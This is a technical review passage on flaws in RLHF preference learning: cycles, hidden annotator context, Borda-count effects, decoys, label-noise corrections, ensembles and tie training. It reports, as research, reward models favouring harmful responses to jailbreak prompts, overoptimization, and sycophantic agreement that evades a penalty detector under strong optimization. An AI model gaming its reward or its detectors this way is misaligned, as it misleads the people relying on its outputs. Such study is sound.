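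Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the noise explanation more directly. They asked seven open-weight models to repeatedly judge every pair among 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life and which person a driverless car should sacrifice. If a judge has one ranking with independent noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Random slips don't break this rule, so it is a stricter test than adding up log-odds.

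The models broke the rule more often than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the prompt wording and item order fixed. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves like a group of voters with several rankings. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted choices on unseen pairs better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on the driverless-car and half-life tasks. On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion. The mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, for example, placed Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in some rankings and 41st in the most common one. The researchers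 acknowledge that correlated errors across comparisons could look the same as a mixture.

### Evidence from people

Few studies have measured how often the people who label preference data produce cycles, and the AI rates above are a poor substitute. Older research on human choice does report cycles. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a larger prize came with worse odds. Some people chose the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when the gap was wide, so their choices formed a cycle. Singh and Davidov cite several later studies with similar findings, and others that dispute how common real intransitivity is.

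Chawla and colleagues also analysed human votes on the driverless-car dilemmas. The votes fitted three rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. A Condorcet cycle requires disagreement like this, but if the 59% ranked everyone identically, the majorities would follow their ranking and could not form a cycle.

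Many preference datasets can't show whether people's preferences form cycles, because of how their developers built them. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences, nearly all from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it came later but earned a higher score. Each comment's score is a single number, so three comments can't form a cycle, whatever the voters thought. The dataset used in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does contain cycles, but its developers created them by taking ratings of responses on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and judging each pair on a different quality.

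Some datasets take the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the two are drawn independently for each prompt, the resulting choice rates always fit the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model can therefore fit such data perfectly whether or not people's preferences contain cycles.

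## Preferences that depend on the annotator, the wording or the options

The cycle in the bread example disappears if each label includes the annotator's group, because scores can represent any one group's ranking. But a reward model normally receives only the prompt and the responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything else that affects the choice.

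### What the reward model never sees

Hidden context can arise because annotators want different things, as the three bread groups do, or because developers combine labels that annotators gave by different standards. Annotators may also know something that the dataset leaves out, such as the date, or have received different instructions that weren't recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random misjudgements as hidden context too, since they are also missing from the reward model's input. Unlike random misjudgements, the annotator, the standard and the instructions are things a developer could in principle record and use in training.

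Annotators labelled half of the pairs in HH-RLHF for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the whole dataset receives no information about which standard applied to which pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested the models on ordinary requests and on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

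| Training labels | Scored the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model favoured the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, although half of its labels came from people who were trying to prevent such responses. This can happen even if every label is correct, because a harmful response can be the more helpful one and the model gives each response a single score.

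The same study gives a way to detect hidden context without extra labels. The researchers trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response, then measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between responses. The rest reflects hidden context. Differences between responses accounted for 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A second type of model gave lower figures for all three (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the measure is useful for comparing datasets under one method, but no fixed value separates good data from bad.

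### Why the learned ranking is a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training still ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate, when choices depend on hidden context. The proof uses the fact that the best fit predicts as many wins for each response as the response actually had. Let f(t) be the share of comparisons that the model expects a response with score t to win:

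f(t) = average over opponents z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(z))))

A higher score always means more expected wins, so f(t) increases with t. At the best fit, f(r(y)) equals the Borda count of y. Because f is the same function for every response, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The step that relies on "the same f" can fail, because it holds only if all responses are compared with the same mix of other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a more general version in which some responses can appear more often than others, provided that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same source. Drawing both from the base policy satisfies this condition, but comparing a new model's responses only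 with an old model's violates it, as does leaving out one comparison in a cycle.

The theorem also assumes unlimited labels and a separate, freely chosen score for each response. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that real datasets are far from this. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. In RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the same kinds of people may not judge every kind of response. It is therefore safer to apply the theorem to broad types of response, such as brief and thorough answers, than to individual responses.

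### How a third colour changes the winner

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people and three colours. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If each person compares every pair once, the wins are as follows.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
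| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red has the highest count, although three of the five people put blue first. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model scores red 0.31 above blue and predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, when they do so 40% of the time. If the developer removes green, only the comparison between red and blue is left, and people prefer blue by three to two.

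The researchers tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them and optimized a policy that names a favourite colour. The policy answered "red" almost every time. When they repeated the experiment without green, it answered "blue" almost every time. With a population whose preferences formed a perfect cycle, the policy settled on green, although the preferences favoured no colour overall.

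The result also depends on how often green appears. If the developer draws both colours in each pair from the same source, red beats blue only when green makes up more than 20% of the draws. Even if people's opinions stay the same, the reward model favours blue when the base policy suggests green 15% of the time, but favours red when it suggests green 25% of the time.

In language, one answer can easily take up a larger share of the candidates because it can be phrased in many nearly identical ways. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count's sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness, and they expect it to matter more as models produce more paraphrases of the same answer. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but it is harder to recognize when two differently worded responses mean the same thing.

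People can also manipulate the count. If two of the three blue supporters pretend to prefer green to red, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. The risk seems minor for ordinary paid annotators, since each has very little effect on the result and no obvious stake in it. An organized group of users rating a public chatbot would be a more realistic concern.

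People disagree about whether red is the wrong answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a model should give the answer that most people want, which is blue. Halpern and colleagues describe the argument that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Here, two of the five people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. The usual criticism of the Borda count is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

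A developer can switch between these outcomes without noticing, because the switch can look like routine noise removal. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority label. Each response's rank then depends on how many head-to-head majorities it wins. Blue wins two, red wins one and green wins none, so the winner changes from red to blue.

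### Irrelevant alternatives and decoys

Green changed the winner without changing anyone's opinion of red or blue. Social choice theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

Researchers who study choice probabilities use the same name for a different condition, a constant ratio. If people choose A twice as often as B, they should still do so when C is also on offer. The Bradley–Terry formula builds in this condition when developers extend it to more than two options:

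P(y chosen) = exp(r(y)) / sum of exp(r) over all the options shown

So a Bradley–Terry reward model assumes that choices have a constant ratio, while its ranking of responses can still violate the condition for groups.

Real choices often break the constant ratio. The best-known case is the decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982. An option becomes more attractive next to a similar option that is clearly worse. Suppose people split evenly between a brief answer about bread and a thorough one. The developer then adds a decoy, a copy of the thorough answer with an obvious mistake. The decoy makes the thorough answer look better, and the choices become 40% brief, 55% thorough and 5% decoy. The ratio of thorough to brief rises from 1 to about 1.4.

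*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents such effects by adding terms to each option's score that depend on which other options are present. In the bread example, the decoy adds log(55/40), or 0.32 points, to the thorough answer. The framework also covers the similarity effect, in which an option takes choices away from one it resembles, and the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when it sits between two extremes. With four options, each can need up to eight terms, one for every combination of the other three, so estimating them all takes far more data than estimating a single score.

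A decoy is a third option, so a comparison of two responses can't contain one. Decoys could still affect annotators who choose among four responses, and perhaps those who remember the previous pair. Huber's experiments used consumer products, so it is less clear how strongly decoys affect people who compare chatbot answers.

### Choosing among more than two responses

A population's choices can break the constant ratio even if every person in it is perfectly consistent. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a population of dog lovers and cat lovers in equal numbers. Offered "dog" and "cat", half choose each. Adding "feline" splits the cat lovers' choices evenly between two words for the same animal, so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. A reward model that scores all three words equally would predict that the share of "dog" falls to a third.

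When similar options split the vote, the learned reward can rank them too low. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another, and every question shows two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. If the two popular messages split their votes evenly, each gets 30% of choices and the unpopular one gets 40%. The best-fitting reward then puts the unpopular kind ahead by log(40/30), or 0.29. If every question had shown one message of each kind, the popular kind would have been ahead by log(60/40), or 0.41.

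Xu and colleagues derived the general rule that the popular kind gets the higher score only if its share of the choices exceeds its average share of the messages shown, counting only questions that show both kinds. If the base policy writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind needs the support of more than 50% of people when questions show two messages, 60% when they show three, 66% when they show four and about 80% when the lists are very long. A base policy that already writes what most people want therefore makes their preference harder to learn.

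An experiment confirmed the effect with a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to write short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, seeking an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each training example offered one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but they now split those choices among three answers.

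The experiment uses one prompt and simulated annotators, though the researchers report similar results for other prompts. Simple arithmetic also predicts the reversal, since 70% split evenly three ways is about 23% each, less than the 30% that went to the single GPT-3.5 answer.

Standard pairwise training avoids this failure, because a pair that contains both kinds of message always contains one of each. Some other methods, such as inclusive learning, fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning trains a policy to reflect the diversity of preferences by matching the ratio of two messages' probabilities to the ratio of people's choices between them. If 60% of people prefer the popular kind, each popular message becomes 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. The policy then writes the popular kind 60% of the time if there are 10 messages of each kind, but only 13% of the time if there are 10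 popular and 100 unpopular messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would push a real policy towards long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has many more possible phrasings than one that takes ten.

They also suggest converting choices from longer lists into pairs. But if the developer counts the chosen message as beating each of the others, the unpopular message in the three-message example still gets 40 wins for every 30 that each popular one gets. Asking annotators to rank all three would solve the problem, because 60% of them would place both popular messages above the unpopular one.

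### Is a cycle incoherent or a mixture?

A group's preferences can form a cycle because its members rank the options differently, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that a single AI model's preferences form cycles for a similar reason. A model learns from the writing of millions of people and the feedback of many annotators, so it may apply different values on different occasions.

In their test, mixtures of rankings often predicted choices better than one ranking did. The test was reasonably strict. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those choices from the rest, so a mixture could not do better merely by fitting noise. They also included random guessing some of the time in the single-ranking model. The mixture's advantage was small or absent for jokes and city populations.

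The number of rankings needed to describe the preferences varied widely. On the driverless-car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's preferences fitted one ranking, the human voters' fitted the equivalent of 2.6, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted the equivalent of 4.9. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B's preferences fitted the equivalent of 3.1. The largest figures are the least certain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

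A mixture of consistent annotators can't explain every cycle. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of such rankings the three choice rates add up to at most 200%. The bread example reaches that limit, with two thirds for each majority. The earlier cycle with rates of 70% adds up to 210%, so no such mixture could produce it. If measured rates add up to more than 200%, and sampling error can't account for the excess, some of the choices depend on which pair the annotator is looking at.

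Below the limit, the rates alone aren't enough to answer the question. Asking annotators to rank all three responses at once would help, because an annotator who applies one standard at a time should then be consistent, even if the standard changes between occasions.

Finding a mixture also doesn't show that its rankings are worth respecting. The human voters' rankings on the driverless-car dilemmas look like real moral disagreement, whereas DeepSeek-R1's rankings of cities reflected confusion. Of the model's triples that included Denver, 13.8% broke the rule that a single noisy ranking must follow, compared with 5.7% of its triples overall. A developer can't distinguish the two cases from a statistical fit, but would want to preserve or at least acknowledge the moral disagreement and correct the confusion about Denver.

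### From a narrow lead to one group's answer

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B and the rest prefer B. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that KL-penalized training multiplies the base probabilities of A and B by p^β and (1 − p)^β respectively, then rescales them. The table gives A's share of responses when the base policy produces both equally often.

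| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the policy matches the population's preferences, and at larger values it exaggerates the majority. Best-of-N exaggerates it further because it ignores the size of the lead. With ten candidates, it returns A 99.9% of the time even if only 51% of people prefer it. With more than two responses, the one with the highest Borda count comes to dominate, and it may not be the majority's favourite. In the colour example, red's share rises from a third to 95% at β = 10, although most people prefer blue.

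The figures for 55% would be the same if annotators had a bias worth 0.2 points, such as favoring answers that agree with them. More careful annotators would correct such a bias. But if 55% of people want brief answers and 45% want thorough ones, everyone may be right about what suits them, and more careful annotators would give the same labels. Here too, telling the two situations apart takes information from outside the labels, such as who the annotators were or how well each answer served them.

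Amplifying a majority preference isn't always bad. If everyone cares equally, always giving the answer that 55% of users prefer satisfies 55% of them, while a policy that gives each answer as often as users prefer it satisfies 50.5% on average. Amplification does harm when the same people are repeatedly outvoted or when the minority has more at stake. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) stresses repeated losses, especially for AI agents that make many decisions in a row under one reward model. It also notes that a preference's influence grows with its frequency in the dataset. If the people who supply most of the labels are a minority of the users, the learned reward can favor their answer over the majority's.

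Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate unequal stakes with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 0.1 points when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 5. Users then gain 0.92 points on average from the mention, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons. If the base policy mentions the grant in half of its responses, the optimized policy at β = 5 mentions it in only 0.1% of its responses.

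This happens because the Borda count uses only each person's ranking of the responses. It would give the same result if the low-income students gained 0.05 points instead of 5. The learned order matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed for every response, but the grant violates that condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

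## Correcting a reward model for noise and for bias

Developers can respond to bad labels by collecting more labels, changing the training loss or adjusting the learned reward. Each remedy relies on an assumption about what caused the errors. Methods for correcting random errors tend to treat any unusual label as a mistake, so they can discard an honest minority view or the few labels that went against a common bias. Methods for correcting bias usually require someone to identify the unwanted feature first, and they can push the policy towards a different flaw.

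### Repeated labels

The simplest remedy for random errors is to ask several annotators about each pair. If one response is clearly better and the flip rate is 20%, the majority of three labels is wrong about 10% of the time. The same budget could pay for labels on new pairs, which would cover more kinds of response, so repeated labels are often most useful for estimating the flip rate on a sample of pairs.

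Keeping only the majority label exaggerates any tendency the annotators have. Suppose they choose a response that expresses agreement over an equally good one 55% of the time. The majority of five annotators then chooses it 59% of the time, and the majority of 25 chooses it 69% of the time. The learned bonus for agreement rises from 0.2 to about 0.4 with five annotators and 0.8 with 25. Majority labels also exaggerate honest differences, with five votes turning a 60–40 split into 68–32. Training on the individual votes avoids this and requires no extra annotation.

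### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Random flips pull every recorded preference towards 50%, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo the average effect. The method comes from the 2013 work of Natarajan and colleagues on noisy labels. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO in 2024. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that records a choice of A, and ℓ(B) the loss for the opposite label. When the dataset records A, the developer uses

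corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(A) − ε × ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2 this is 1.33 × ℓ(A) − 0.33 × ℓ(B). If the model scores A 1 point above B, ℓ(A) is 0.313 and ℓ(B) is 1.313. The corrected loss is then −0.020 for a recorded choice of A and 1.647 for a recorded choice of B. An annotator who meant to choose A records A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the loss on the intended label.

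The correction restores the average but not the information that the flips destroyed. It also encourages memorization, because once the model fits a label, each further point of reward gap lowers the corrected loss by about a third of a point, without limit. A model trained on one label per pair can therefore keep lowering its loss by fitting every label more confidently, including the flipped ones.

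Label smoothing uses the loss (1 − α) × ℓ(A) + α × ℓ(B), where α is a small number that the developer chooses. At α = 0.2, the reward gap that minimizes the loss on any single label is 1.39, and training narrows wider gaps. This limits overconfidence, but it also shrinks gaps that label flips had already shrunk.

Developers can also use the earlier formula for recorded shares to convert the model's prediction of what annotators favour into a prediction of what the dataset records, flips included, and compute the loss from that. A label that strongly contradicts the model then has little influence because, given the model's prediction, it is more likely to be a slip than the annotator's actual preference.

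The table compares the four losses with ε and α set to 0.2. The learned gaps assume unlimited data and a true gap of 1. The last two columns show how strongly one label pushes the gap toward the recorded choice, depending on the probability the model assigns to that choice.

| Loss | Learned gap with 20% flips | Learned gap with no flips | Push from a label the model considers 2% likely | Push from a label the model considers 98% likely |
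| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| Flips included in the prediction | 1.00 | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The no-flips column shows what happens when a developer mistakes ordinary disagreement for labeling slips. Both corrections produce a gap twice the true one. On any pair that annotators decide by more than 80 to 20, the corrected gap grows without limit.

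### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Annotators mislabel some pairs more often than others, so a single error rate ε fits few datasets well. *When Human Preferences Flip* also includes label flips in the prediction, but it estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. A small logistic model predicts this rate from the lengths of the responses, the predictability of their text and the reward gap between them. Training alternates between this model and the policy. If the estimated rate for a pair exceeds 50%, training pushes the policy towards the response that was labelled as worse.

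The researchers tested the method with Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. They reversed the labels that a simulated flipping model selected and measured accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Share of labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | Flip rate estimated for each pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
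| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels reversed, the method reached 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. Its responses beat the starting model's 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for ordinary DPO.

These results are impressive, but the test suited the method. The simulated flips came from a logistic model based on the same kinds of feature the method uses, and every pair scoring above a threshold was reversed. This made the pattern learnable, which may be why accuracy was higher with 40% of labels reversed than with 10%. The researchers did make the task harder by letting the method use only length.

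In real data, label frequencies alone can't distinguish preferences from labeling errors. Suppose annotators choose a certain kind of response 30% of the time. They may prefer it 30% of the time and never mislabel a pair, or they may prefer it 90% of the time and mislabel 75% of the pairs. The formula gives the same label frequencies in both cases, and only the assumed form of the flipping model separates them. A real preference that depends on length could therefore look like a high flip rate on pairs of unequal length.

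### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models on the same data can help find doubtful labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten on HH-RLHF, with the data in different orders, and averaged the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the response the human had rejected received the higher average reward. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the models disagreed most strongly with the label, compared with 54% of pairs with an average gap near zero and 96% of those where the models agreed most strongly with the label. Reversing the labels on the fifth of training pairs where the models disagreed most with the label made those pairs useful for training.

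The same procedure would strengthen a bias. If annotators choose the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons between equally good answers, all ten models learn to favour agreement. If the developer then reverses every label that contradicts the models, the labels will favour the agreeing response in 100% of those comparisons.

Developers can also combine the models' scores during optimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used open models to repeat Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, treating the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Each ensemble contained five smaller models trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. They reversed 25% of the labels in the main noisy version of the experiment and 35% in a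 further test.

The researchers combined the scores from an ensemble of five reward models by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, ensembles raised the final true reward over a single model's by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with 25% label noise. Taking the mean still led to overoptimization on noisy labels, but the other two methods prevented it. In reinforcement learning, those two methods needed only a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, while a single model needed one 20 times as large.

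Disagreement between the five models identifies responses whose scores depend on chance differences in training. Every model learns a bias in the labels, so the bias doesn't make them disagree. Suppose each score is the response's quality, plus 0.2 if the response agrees with the user, plus an error that differs between models. Averaging the scores shrinks the error but leaves the 0.2 in place. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance also leaves it in place, because each lowers the scores of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user by the same amount on average. With best-of-N, the 0.2 has slightly more effect after averaging, since less random variation affects the ranking. An ensemble also doesn't remove all of the damage from random labeling errors, because models trained on identical labels can memorize the same flipped labels.

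### When a noise filter meets patterned errors

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested how well the noise filter RIME works when labeling errors follow a pattern. RIME finds labels that clash with the reward model's predictions and removes or reverses them. Its designers built it for uniform noise, in which every label is equally likely to flip. The researchers trained simulated robots on three control tasks (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and ran further tests on robot-arm tasks. A program compared short stretches of movement by their true reward, and the researchers reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers.

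The table gives RIME's average final reward on HalfCheetah for each noise type.

| Which labels the researchers reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random selection (uniform) | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that look similar to a neural network encoder | 601 | 532 | 369 | 212 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in joint forces | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
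| Pairs with the closest predicted rewards (uncertain pairs) | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs where the wrong label looks most plausible to the reward model | 565 | 531 | 408 | 26 |
| Similar and uncertain pairs | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Similar (encoder) and uncertain pairs | 569 | 410 | 433 | 251 |
| Pairs that differ in joint forces and are uncertain | 522 | 497 | 403 | 79 |

RIME's reward was lower with patterned noise than with uniform noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. At the 10% noise rate, it was lower with patterned noise in 20 of 24 comparisons across the three tasks. Each reward is an average of five runs, which often varied widely. For instance, the standard deviation for uncertain pairs at 10% was 222, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

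A filter of this type has trouble with uncertain pairs because neither label strongly contradicts a prediction near 50%. The researchers also reversed every label in the uncertain group, which is closer to a consistent error on some pairs than to noise. Reversing the labels on pairs of similar movements did less harm on Walker, probably because similar movements earn similar rewards.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME, which has a noise filter, with three methods that don't. At least one of the three beat RIME in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, this would happen in 75% of settings, so RIME did better than chance on Walker and Quadruped, and only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against it. Among the methods without a filter, RUNE tended to be the most stable, while SURF, which creates extra labels from its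 own reward model, was often the worst.

AI annotators' errors also followed a pattern. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images, yet the controller still learned. The controller failed completely with uniform noise at the same rate. A larger model mislabelled only 7% of pairs but gave worse results than uniform noise at that rate, so errors on similar pairs are not reliably harmless, though the larger model's result comes from a single run.

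These experiments used simulated robots, so we can't assume the exact rates hold for language models. But they show that the share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of whether a filter will work.

### Varied annotators and matched pairs

A developer can try to reduce bias at its source by changing who labels the data. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having different people write the prompts and label the responses might reduce agreement bias, but this would not help if annotators favor agreement because they find it kinder.

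Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, showed when variety among annotators is enough to separate legitimate features from bias. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of hidden features. If every annotator cares about all the legitimate features, and no illegitimate feature influences everyone, then the legitimate features are the ones common to all annotators, and a model can recover them given enough variety. The method can't distinguish a bias that everyone shares from a real value. It would also discard a real need that only some annotators recognize, such as the low-income students' interest in the Pell Grant.

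Another option is to compare responses that match on the suspected feature. If both answers are the same length, a preference for length can't affect the choice. But finding or writing matched answers takes work, and if a reward model is trained only on them, the labels contain no information about how much length should count. The pretrained model's tendencies then determine how the reward model treats length. Wu's reward models, for example, favoured longer answers even when their training labels were coin tosses.

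Developers can reweight existing preference pairs instead of collecting new labels. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. They then retrained Gemma 2 9B with weights chosen to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard cases, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy cases, where the right answer did. It also fell by 1.5 points where the styles matched, so the model relied less on style but became no better at judging content. The retrained model also did worse on safety prompts that should be answered. They traced most of that decline to a small class of training pairs, and a more detailed target reduced the losses on easy cases.

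### Training on ties

Ties provide the information that matched pairs leave out. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding pairs of responses that have equal true value but differ in unwanted features. The developer labels each tie at random or includes it twice with opposite labels, and leaves the loss function unchanged. When both labels are included, the loss on a tie is lowest when the two responses have equal scores, and training pushes the scores together more strongly the further apart they are.

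In their theory, an unwanted feature can gain weight in two ways. It may predict the annotators' choices directly, or it may correlate with real quality and receive some of the weight that belongs to quality. Both depend on how the developer collected the pairs, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. In a test that reversed the usual correlations, a neural network's accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work.

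In the simplest case, ties dilute a bias. Suppose annotators choose agreement 55% of the time between equally good responses, and the developer adds an equal number of ties with balanced labels. Agreement now wins 52.5% of the comparisons, and its bonus in the learned reward halves from 0.2 to 0.1. Cutting the bonus to 0.02 would take nine ties for every original comparison.

A developer can save effort by choosing ties on which the current model is most wrong. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, first trained a model without ties, then picked the ties to which it gave the largest reward gaps. Their main language task asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with quality in training. When the test data reversed that correlation,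 accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where safer answers usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

In both tasks the researchers knew which features were irrelevant, so they could construct ties reliably, which is harder in ordinary text. If a developer treats a long answer and its shortened version as a tie, but the shortening removed a necessary warning, training teaches the model to ignore the warning. Even a true tie can increase reliance on unwanted features, because lowering the weight on one of them changes the best weights for the others.

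Ties can also lower performance on the task itself. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw this in translation and summarization when they trained ordinary DPO on tied pairs as if one response had won. The drop disappeared when they used versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome.

### Subtracting a penalty

If the labels can't be fixed, a developer can subtract points for the unwanted behaviour before optimizing. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common than it was in the base policy:

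λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's agreeing responses to a prompt, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. The developer subtracts λ from the reward of every agreeing response. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one that optimization would have produced without this penalty.

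If every agreeing response has a bonus of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 at any β. If the bonus varies between responses, the penalty depends on the optimization strength β. In the earlier example of polite reassurances mixed with a few outrageous endorsements, the penalty is almost zero at β = 0.1, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 10. A developer who tunes the penalty on a lightly optimized policy would set it too low for a more strongly optimized one.

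The penalty brings agreement back down to the base policy's rate, but no lower. Since a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It controls only the average agreement across these prompts, so agreement can still rise on some of them.

The correction depends on detecting which prompts contain a false belief and which responses agree with it. Suppose the base policy agrees in 20% of responses, agreement carries a bonus of 0.2, and the detector misses one agreeing response in ten because the endorsement is subtle. With a penalty of 0.2, agreement still rises to 29% at β = 10 and 61% at β = 20. At β = 20 the detector misses 86% of the agreeing responses, because optimization favours those that escape the penalty.

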